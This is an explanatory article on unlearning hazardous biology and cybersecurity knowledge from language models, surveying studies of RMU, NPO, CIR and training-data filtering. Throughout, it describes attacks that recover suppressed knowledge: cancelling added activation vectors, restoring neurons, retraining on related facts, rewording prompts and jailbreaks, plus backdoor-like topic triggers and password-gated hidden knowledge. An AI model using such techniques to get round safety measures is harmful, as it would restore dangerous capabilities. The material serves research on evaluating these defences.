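Suppose each activation has only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10. Training then pushes every hazardous activation towards (6, 8). It could do this by moving them all to exactly that point, so that later layers could no longer distinguish one hazardous text from another. But it could also add (6, 8) to each of them.

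| Hazardous text | Original activation | Squared distance from (6, 8) | Activation after adding (6, 8) | Squared distance from (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (1, 2) | 61 | (7, 10) | 5 |
| Text 2 | (−2, 1) | 113 | (4, 9) | 5 |

Adding the vector cuts the total by 94%, from 174 to 10. With *c* at 100, the cut would be more than 99.9%. Training therefore provides little pressure to destroy the information rather than merely cover it up. After the addition, the two texts still have different activations, and anyone who subtracts (6, 8) gets the originals back.

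The added vector can still ruin the model's answers. Most language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. If the added vector is 50 times as long as the original activation, the original makes up only about 2% of the result after rescaling, and later layers compute mostly with noise.

Li and colleagues reported that RMU greatly reduced WMDP scores and mostly preserved general abilities. A public RMU version of Meta's Llama 3 8B shows the typical pattern. It scores 28.0% on the biology questions, compared with 73.2% for the original model, but still gets 62.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among four, a score of *s* means that it knows a share

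(4*s* − 1)/3

of the answers. By that formula, the share falls from 64% to 4%.

Li and colleagues also called the method robust, because neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts had recovered the knowledge. They recommended it mainly to companies that keep their weights private, and acknowledged that it was vulnerable to attackers who had the weights. For subjects such as cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, they suggested giving approved professionals the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. They were therefore not claiming that the knowledge was gone from the weights, though the word "unlearning" makes it easy to think so.

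### A vector that someone can subtract

Later in 2024, two researchers examined the activations of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight language model. The model answered questions about hazardous subjects with gibberish, such as the word "The" followed by blank lines. Starting at the layer that RMU had targeted, about a quarter of the way through the model, the activations suddenly became much larger and no longer resembled the original model's. The model was adding one large vector to its activations for texts about hazardous biology and another for texts about cyberattacks.

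The researchers cancelled both vectors, and the model wrote coherent sentences again. It also regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. RMU had therefore hidden much of the knowledge.

The census shows why a fixed vector protects so little. Differential privacy draws new noise for every figure, so a reader who learns one true figure cannot correct the others. If the invented clinic instead added 7 to all its counts, anyone who found out one true count could work out the rest. RMU picks its vector's direction at random, but it uses the same vector for every text on a subject.

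It is less clear what happened to the other 29% and 55%. RMU, as Li and colleagues implemented it, changed what certain parts of the model add to the activations but not when those parts respond. Parts that once supplied facts about viruses may now supply noise instead, in which case their old contribution is gone. The researchers suspected this, but their attempts to confirm it were inconclusive. In one example consistent with this suspicion, the original model named a mutation that makes a virus resistant to a drug, while the RMU version with the noise cancelled wrote fluently that no such mutation was known. But cancelling a vector is an imprecise repair, so knowledge it fails to restore may still be in the weights.

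Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unlearning in general, finding that many current methods leave knowledge that others can recover.

### Six methods on one model

In 2026 another researcher repeated the experiment on six public versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained with a different unlearning method. ILU-RMU is a variant of RMU designed to resist later fine-tuning. NPO lowers the probability the model assigns to the hazardous texts, and NPO-ILU is its fine-tuning-resistant variant. GradDiff increases the model's error on hazardous text while limiting its error on other text. IDK-AP trains the model to reply that it does not know.

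| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | The same after cancelling a vector | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 62.5% | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| ILU-RMU | 65.3% | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| NPO | 54.6% | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| IDK-AP | 47.3% | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |
| NPO-ILU | 54.7% | 27.2% | no confirmed recovery | – |
| GradDiff | 24.9% | 26.4% | no confirmed recovery | – |

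Cancelling random vectors produced no significant recovery, and general knowledge stayed about the same, so the recovery was not just a side effect of disturbing the model. The finding about RMU therefore holds for a second model and a close variant of the method.

The two methods with no confirmed recovery are not convincing cases of real removal. GradDiff's score on general knowledge was no better than guessing, so it had wrecked the whole model and not just its knowledge of biology. The NPO-ILU version wrote incoherent text. The NPO version did too, on every subject, so its 64% is also hard to interpret. IDK-AP is the most interesting case because most of the lost accuracy did not come back, but the model had also become weaker at everything else. The researcher tried only one kind of cancellation, with different settings, and knowledge can be hidden in other ways.

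Another possibility was that the models had only learned to refuse. In most of the six, the researcher could not isolate a vector that controlled refusals. In the ILU-RMU version, cancelling such a vector reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but the biology score did not recover, and the statistical margin ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Refusal and unlearning were separate in that model, so anyone who tried only removing refusals would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

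### What one neuron adds

These experiments treated the disturbance as a single vector and did not identify which parts of the model produce it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for those parts in public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity portion of WMDP. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme.

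A *neuron* in such a model is a small unit that responds more or less strongly to the current activation and then adds something to it. If neuron *i* responds with strength *n*ᵢ, it adds *n*ᵢ**w**ᵢ, where **w**ᵢ is a vector fixed by training. After a group of neurons has acted, the activation **x** becomes

**x** + *n*₁**w**₁ + *n*₂**w**₂ + …

Researchers had mostly given up on reading single neurons, because the same neuron often responds to unrelated texts. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that it helps to look at what a neuron adds as well as what it responds to. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and about the fourth Gospel, whose author is called John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases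 they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

That neuron also shows why precise removal is difficult, because disabling it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools might damage its knowledge of the Bible. Changing one neuron is also rarely enough. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two studies, it took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model lose a fact, for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When the researchers disrupted the neurons behind the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A model that has lost a fact may therefore still give a confident and plausible answer.

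### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

WMDP is usually a test of letters. The model receives a question with options A to D, and the tester checks which letter it considers most likely. A tester can also leave out the letters and compare how likely the model finds the text of each answer. Suppose an unlearned model gives these probabilities when asked in what year the World Health Organization was founded:

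| Answer | Probability of the letter | Probability of the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| A. 1945 | 30% | 2% |
| B. 1946 | 24% | 3% |
| C. 1948 | 22% | 9% |
| D. 1949 | 24% | 5% |

The model chooses A, which is wrong, and over many questions like this it would score about as well as someone guessing. But it still gives 1948 the highest probability of the four texts. (The last column does not add up to 100% because the model could write something else.) For answers of several words, a tester has to adjust for length, since each extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer.

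The cybersecurity part of WMDP has 1,987 questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give, on the usual test, which scores the answer letter a model chooses. 凤凰网 reports that when Shone and Dunlap compared the texts of the answers instead, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

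Chance alone would put the correct answer first about 25% of the time. Even with only 500 questions, a model would exceed 29% by chance only about once in forty tries, so chance cannot explain a majority. Those 14 models had kept a good deal of information about the right answers, regardless of which letters they chose.

### Disruption by topic and suppression near the output

Shone and Dunlap compare one mechanism to a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity. Certain neurons disrupt the rest of the calculation when such text appears, but mostly don't affect it on other subjects. This matches what the earlier experiments found in RMU. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test belonged to this group.

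In two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in one overall direction. When the researchers removed only that shift, the share of questions for which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few models, they restored several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers ranked first again.

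If making a model lose one fact usually takes dozens or hundreds of neurons, a few dozen could hardly store the answers to a whole subject. They more likely act as a switch that blocks access to knowledge stored elsewhere. The comparison is only suggestive, since the 18 facts were not about hacking.

The other mechanism acts in later layers. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the correct answer seemed to emerge about halfway through the layers and then fall behind other answers near the output. Some neurons that respond to every kind of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, or several hundred times as active with TAR.

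This can spoil an answer without removing it. Suppose the final scores are 5 for "1948", 4 for "1949" and 1 for "the", and one neuron contributes 0.1 to the score for "the". If the neuron becomes 50 times as active, its contribution rises to 5 and the score for "the" rises to 5.9. The model now writes "the", but still ranks "1948" above "1949". A neuron that responds to every text will also disrupt the model's output on harmless ones, which may be why the NPO version of Llama 3 8B wrote incoherently on all subjects.

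*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding vectors to their activations. Vectors built from general questions about the models' intentions worked no better than random ones. Vectors built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model would not normally know the trigger. A backdoor in an unlearned model is unusually vulnerable to this method because everyone knows its trigger, which is the subject the developer says the model has forgotten.

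### How far the neuron evidence goes

Shone and Dunlap reasonably conclude that most of the methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge. But "14 of 23" is not an estimate of how often unlearning fails, because the 23 models were those that happened to be public, and several were made with related methods and so would tend to fail together. The other nine may also have kept the knowledge, with their correct answers hidden in a way that ranking the texts could not detect.

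The figure could also overstate how much knowledge remained after unlearning. Some correct answers are easy to recognise from their wording alone, for instance because the wrong ones fit the question badly. A model is more likely to have answered such questions correctly in the first place, so they will be over-represented among those the researchers used. The true baseline is therefore probably above 25%, though it would have to be far higher to explain the result in most of the 14 models.

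Cybersecurity also overlaps with ordinary programming more than virology overlaps with school biology, so even a model retrained without the hazardous texts might get many of the answers right. None of these experiments included such a model, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining accuracy a perfect method would have removed.

Restoring the neurons to their earlier state required the original model, and the experiment on Zephyr-7B also used the original to find the vectors. An attacker who had the original would not need the unlearned copy. If a company released only the unlearned version, attackers would have to find another way to recover the knowledge. The results are therefore strong evidence about where the knowledge is, but weaker evidence about how easily an outsider could extract it.

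There is some reason to trust the neuron readings themselves. Shone and Dunlap also tested them on 58 models with hidden behaviours that the researchers already knew about, such as a false belief or a secret word. An AI auditor that could see only the models' outputs described the behaviour correctly in 40% of its attempts. Giving it a second tool, which exaggerated the effects of fine-tuning, raised this to 61%, and adding the neuron readings raised it to 75%. That last gain of 14 points is the fairest measure of what the readings contribute. It is useful, but even with all the tools the auditor was wrong a quarter of the time, and another copy of the same AI model graded its answers.

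### From recognising an answer to using it

A model can fail a multiple-choice test even when it has the knowledge being tested. In early experiments, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a set of two-choice questions with 100% accuracy. When the prompt mentioned a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing, although nothing had been removed from the model.

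An ordinary letter score near 25% therefore fits at least four situations: the knowledge is gone, noise covers it, the model avoids the right answer because the question seems harmful, or the model is too damaged to answer anything. A general-knowledge test can help identify such damage, as it did for GradDiff, but the NPO version scored 54.6% on general knowledge and still could not write a coherent answer. Harabor and colleagues likewise warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing. A developer who reports only these scores may overlook both hidden knowledge and damage to the rest of the model.

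High scores, on the other hand, can overstate what a model knows. After the 2026 experiment recovered part of the lost biology score, the researcher read a small sample of the models' explanations for questions where their answers had changed. Only 40% of the RMU version's explanations and 47% of the ILU-RMU version's supported the correct answer. Many of the others contradicted the answer the model had chosen.

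This does not mean that more than half of the recovery was illusory, because the unlearned models also explained themselves badly when they had not lost the fact. For questions they had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63% of their explanations supported the answer, while the original model contradicted itself only about 7% of the time. Some of the gap probably reflects damage from unlearning that the cancellation did not repair.

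Picking the right answer out of four is also much easier than producing it. In the invented WHO example, the model ranks 1948 first but would write it only 9% of the time. An attacker who wants to carry out a long laboratory procedure needs the model to produce many correct steps in the right order. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all the steps of a 20-step procedure right only about 12% of the time.

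If a developer says that hazardous knowledge is no longer in the weights, the model's ability to reliably rank the correct answers first is good evidence against the claim, even if it can't explain any of them. If the developer says only that the model gives attackers no practical help, that ability is much weaker evidence, and testers should ask the model to write answers and complete whole tasks. Even those tests would only measure the model as released. An attacker with the weights can train it further, and very little training may undo the noise that makes it useless.

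## Testing whether forgotten facts can be recovered

If an unlearned model can state the forgotten facts after being retrained on them, it may have kept them all along or just learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this ambiguity by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, *T* and *V*, so that nobody could guess the facts in *V* from those in *T*. They retrain the model on *T* alone and then test it on *V*.

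Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the dates of four events, but the unlearning method only teaches it to add a year to each date. A tester then retrains the model on the correct dates of the first two events.

| Event | Group | True year | Answer after unlearning | Answer after retraining on *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of the WHO | *T* | 1948 | 1949 | 1948 |
| First Moon landing | *T* | 1969 | 1970 | 1969 |
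| First ascent of Everest | *V* | 1953 | 1954 | 1953 |
| Nationalisation of the Suez Canal | *V* | 1956 | 1957 | 1956 |

The retraining data did not mention Everest or Suez, so the two correct dates in *V* must have come from the model's weights. Retraining taught the model to stop adding a year. If the method had removed all four dates, the model would have relearned the two in the retraining data and had to guess the dates for Everest and Suez.

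Two right answers could be luck, so Deeb and Roger tested the model on 157 multiple-choice questions for each set of facts, after retraining it on 628 others. A model that guessed at random among four options would usually score between 18% and 32%.

The groups also have to be independent. If *T* helped to predict *V*, as the DNA around James Watson's missing gene helped to predict the gene, a higher score would not be evidence that the model had kept the facts in *V*. Deeb and Roger therefore used the dates of twentieth-century events, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and unrelated subjects from MMLU. They also invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never seen those birthdays was retrained on four-fifths of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, which is within the range expected from guessing.

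### How much came back

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. They measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on *V* after the same retraining).

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing inflates this figure slightly. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. After a correction for guessing, the model would have kept about 81% of what it knew. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

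The birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, were an exception. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) explains that an earlier version of the experiment seemed to recover the birthdays too, until a reviewer noticed that some names appeared twice with different dates. Roger concludes that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. This warning is based on one dataset, but it matters because many benchmarks add their facts this way.

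A reader of Roger's post objected that the test might be too strict. If someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the gap might be so distinctive that a little retraining would restore the rest. This could happen with the plot of a novel, whose parts depend on each other, but it is a poor explanation for the recovery of independent facts. If the model can work out from the gap when climbers first reached the top of Everest, then it still contains information about the date.

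A low score on *V* is harder to interpret because a method could pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. To see how selective the hiding could be, they taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then changed only the second half to make it forget some birthdays and keep others. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, though perhaps not every kind.

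### What the attacker already knows

The facts in *T* are the attacker's auxiliary information. Someone who knew a few of a Netflix subscriber's ratings could find that person's record and read the rest. An attacker can likewise use some of the facts a model has "forgotten" to recover others.

Auxiliary information is easier to find for this attack than for a linkage attack. The Netflix attacker had to know something about the subscriber being identified, but the facts in *T* only have to be of the same kind as the target. In the example, the attacker knows nothing about Everest. Such facts can be found in a textbook, so a developer can't reasonably rule out this attack by assuming that attackers lack them.

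Recovering forgotten facts may not even require training on a related text, such as a textbook. The benchmark study *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unrelated material also weakened unlearning. The damage varied by method, and GradDiff and NPO generally withstood retraining on related facts better than RMU did.

### Reworded questions about invented authors

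Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can try to recover forgotten facts by rephrasing their questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts tested how well this works in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They used TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, testers can control what a model learns about them.

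The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on all 200 authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them (40 questions). The standard forgetting score compares each resulting model with one trained without those two authors. A score near 1 means a statistical test found almost no difference between them.

For the attack, another language model reworded each question in eight styles and tried again when an attempt failed. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

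| Method | Forgetting score | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO's forgetting score was almost perfect, yet about three-quarters of the responses still leaked facts that were supposed to be forgotten. Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time, although that figure is based on a different measure of leakage.

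The study is small, and its threshold for a leak is low. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong, made-up answer as a leak. Some answers are also easy to guess, such as the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti, who was born in Kuwait City.

The most useful figure missing from the study is the leakage rate for a model trained without the two authors. If such a model also "leaked" half the time through lucky guesses and generous judging, the unlearning methods would have done much better than the table suggests. Without that figure, the study is only weak evidence of how much the models remembered, though it is still good evidence that the forgetting score misses something.

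Rewording fails against some unlearning methods on some subjects. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods by turning WMDP's biology questions into poems and conversations, translating them, and adding irrelevant text. Seven of the methods withstood these changes. With the eighth, ELM, one kind of irrelevant text raised accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model.

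Retraining recovers much of what RMU hides, as does cancelling the vector it adds, so Jang and colleagues went too far in taking RMU's resistance as a sign of robust removal. Hong, Yu and colleagues argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that testers should also examine the weights, as the neuron studies did, because hidden knowledge can be recovered.

RMU leaked the most in the TOFU study but barely at all in this one. The two studies used different models, facts and attacks, so a developer should not assume that good results on one benchmark will carry over to another.

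### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

A model can also resist attacks because unlearning has destroyed more than it was supposed to. For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wrote 100 safe questions about biology and 100 about cybersecurity that resemble WMDP's in subject and technical level. Llama 3 8B answered all the biology questions correctly before unlearning. After unlearning with each of five methods, its accuracy on them was between 26% and 48%.

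RMU had the lowest score, about what guessing would give, and was also the hardest to break. The strongest of several jailbreaks raised its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions only from 25% to 28%, compared with 26% to 60% for SimNPO. RMU's apparent strength on this model may therefore come partly from a general loss of biology knowledge. A broad test can miss such damage. On another model, Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the general knowledge score by only about one percentage point but halved accuracy on the safe biology questions, from 98% to 47%. An AI model wrote these questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. Some of the biology questions may be flawed, but a few bad questions could not explain so large a drop.

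Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They used Wikipedia to produce 352,961 questions on subjects at varying distances from 584 WMDP topics. With all eight methods, accuracy fell most on subjects near the target and generally less on those further away. But it fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics.

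These results seem to conflict, since Diamant and colleagues found severe damage to neighbouring knowledge. The style of the questions may explain the difference. Diamant's questions imitate WMDP's language and technical depth, while Rinberg's questions test facts from an encyclopaedia and may be easier. If unlearning depends partly on how a question is worded, it could stop a model from answering safe questions written in the style of WMDP, while the model still answers plainly worded questions about hazardous topics.

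It is also hard to predict which facts a model will forget together. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, studied this with personal details, such as email addresses, from the published emails of the energy company Enron. They gave an unlearning method only some of the details and measured how far the others faded. For each pair of details, they also calculated

∇*L*₁ · ∇*L*₂,

where ∇*L* is the *gradient*, the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly raise the model's error on that detail. The product is large when both details call for similar changes. It correlated strongly with forgetting (*r* = 0.73), whereas links between people who had emailed each other did not (*r* = −0.04). What mattered was whether two details depended on the weights in similar ways, and a list of someone's contacts would not reveal that.

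This may also be why the split-facts test works. If the facts in *T* and *V* share many weights, retraining on *T* will reverse the changes that suppressed *V*.

### Methods built to survive retraining

If shared weights make unlearning easy to reverse, a method that avoids changing them might work better. Sondej and Yang (2025) tried such a method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They found that a weight change meant to erase "The capital of France is Paris" affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. One way to make "Paris" less likely is to damage the model's understanding of the word "capital". Later training on any text about capitals can repair that damage and restore the fact about Paris.

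CIR removes what many texts have in common before it calculates each change to the weights. Suppose the model represents the two facts as follows, with the first number standing for "capital of a country".

| | Representation | Effect of an ordinary change | Effect after removing the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Paris | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Spain and Madrid | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |

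An ordinary change aimed at Paris follows (2, 1, 0). Its effect on each fact is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, which gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 for Paris and 2 × 2 = 4 for Madrid. Without the shared number, the change follows (0, 1, 0) and has no effect on Madrid. In a real model, CIR identifies the shared directions as those along which the activations and gradients vary most.

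Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a mathematical reason for expecting this to work. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction *k* is about

1 − e^(−*c*σₖ²*t*),

where σₖ² is how much activations vary along that direction, *t* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of a change along one direction, it will reverse only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore directs the training objective towards directions with little variance. Developers can combine it with CIR.

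Xiao and colleagues ran the split-facts test on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining on *T*.

| Forgotten facts | Original model | RMU | CIR | CIR with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

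With the combined method, the model's score stayed close to chance even after the attack. Its general knowledge score was 64 to 65%, compared with 65.1% originally, whereas RMU reduced it to between 46% and 57%. This substantial improvement weakens the case that all unlearning merely hides knowledge.

A low score on *V* after retraining on *T* does not settle whether the facts are gone. Retraining on *T* recovers *V* by repairing what the two groups share, and CIR and MCU are designed to leave that alone. The method may therefore have removed the facts, or it may have hidden them one by one, which is the case Deeb and Roger said their test might miss. Their test did catch the selective hiding they created themselves, but they had used an ordinary method to create it.

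Under the formula, an attacker in the example above who retrained for 100 times as many steps would reverse 95% of the change along the low-variance direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue that the effects of the attacker's training examples would tend to cancel out along such directions, so retraining for longer would not reliably help. This is plausible, but it comes from the same simplified analysis. They also leave jailbreaks for later work.

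Earlier defences against retraining give some reason for caution. Deeb and Roger broke one, RepNoise, by trying more training settings. Another, TAR, failed when attackers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A commenter on Roger's post described a worse possibility, in which a model resists retraining but still reveals its knowledge to anyone with a password. Such a model would pass the split-facts test with the knowledge still in its weights.

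CIR has also worked only on a small scale. Sondej and Yang used 144 questions on biology and 203 on cybersecurity. They estimate that real protection would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. Someone would have to write those facts down, and the list would be dangerous. They also expect the method to suit facts better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may depend on the directions that CIR does not change.

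### Controlling the outputs of a hosted model

A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can stop outsiders from retraining the model, so the model's outputs may matter more than what it stores. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) want developers to judge unlearning by outputs instead of by comparison with a retrained model, the standard used in certified unlearning. They argue that a small difference in weights can produce a large difference in behaviour, and that a dishonest developer can forge a record of retraining. They also confirmed Bogen and colleagues' warning about honest retraining, finding that an image model drew the cartoon character SpongeBob although its training data did not include him.

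Their alternative sets two targets. Let *a* be 1 if the model gives the correct information and 0 if it does not. Then

Pr[*a* = 1] ≥ 1 − α on questions it should answer, and

Pr[*a* = 0] ≥ β on questions it should not.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of permitted questions correctly and reveal the answer to at most 1% of forbidden ones. An auditor can check this with a fresh sample of questions, without seeing the weights or the training records. Developers could meet the targets by changing the weights, filtering answers or both.

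The guarantee holds only if users' questions resemble the auditor's sample, and attackers deliberately choose unusual ones. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this and point to statistical methods that allow for some difference between the two sets of questions. Judging by how much rewording mattered in the TOFU study, those methods would have to handle large differences. Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 has an 87% chance of at least one leak. A company would therefore need to limit or monitor repeated attempts as well as measure the average leak rate.

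Deeb and Roger agree that safety may require only that knowledge be hard enough to reach, but they prefer removing it because testers have often overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks. Removal is the better standard for an open-weight model, since anyone can retrain it. Alkhatib and colleagues do not limit their proposal to hosted models, but they treat protecting the weights as a separate and equally necessary task.

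Chen and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online service, so an attacker could retrain it even if the company keeps the weights private. The company could reject training data about hazardous subjects, but that may not be enough if fine-tuning on unrelated material also weakens unlearning.

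## Keeping hazardous text out of training

A developer can leave hazardous text out of the training data instead of trying to make the model unlearn it later. Privacy specialists call the equivalent advice *data minimisation*. For example, a clinic that never asks for its patients' birth dates cannot leak them. Filtering produces the kind of model that certified unlearning tries to match, one trained without the forget set, and the developer has to train it only once.

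But people can often work out a fact that nobody recorded, as a reader could infer Anna Berg's diagnosis from her medicine. Similarly, a developer could remove every sentence that says the WHO was founded in 1948, and a model could still infer the date from an article about the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A filter's success therefore depends on what it leaves in as well as on how much hazardous text it catches.

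### Models that never read the papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on hazardous biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw everything and the others saw filtered versions. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for technical terms from a list. Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 scientific documents that accompany WMDP's biology questions. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.
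2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

For the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, their strong filter did the same and removed 9.4% of documents, while their weak filter used the classifier and removed 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

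The unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. When testers had the models rank the answer texts instead of choosing a letter, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the usual multiple-choice test, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with *circuit breaking*. Like RMU, this method scrambles a trained model's activations when a hazardous subject comes up. The researchers found no loss of general ability from filtering.

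The larger difference appeared when researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted throughout. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. This is the result one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge.

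This is much better evidence of missing knowledge than any unlearning method in the earlier experiments produced. It still has limits, some of which O'Brien and colleagues point out. An attack with 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% as long as the original training, and someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to hold attackers back more than the cost of computing. This is plausible for unpublished laboratory knowledge but less so for published papers. The filter's list of terms also came from documents that accompany WMDP, so the filter may have removed the knowledge that WMDP measures more thoroughly than it removed hazardous biology in general.

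A filtered model can also use information that someone puts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The models had lost facts about biology but could still understand a text about it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Data minimisation has the same weakness, because a clinic that never records a diagnosis cannot control what a patient's neighbour already knows.

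### From 90.5% to 81% on a hacking test

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks but kept material on general programming. It was about to publish the weights and did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

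*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports on Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

The cuts to the training data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. An attacker who downloads the released model therefore still gets a model far more capable than K3.

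One reason is that Moonshot filtered only part of the training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the growing hacking ability to two sources in the later training: security material mixed into the general text, and security exercises used in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Moonshot removed both. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so anything K3 had learned about computer security was already in the weights, just as a clinic that stops asking for birth dates still has the ones in its old files.

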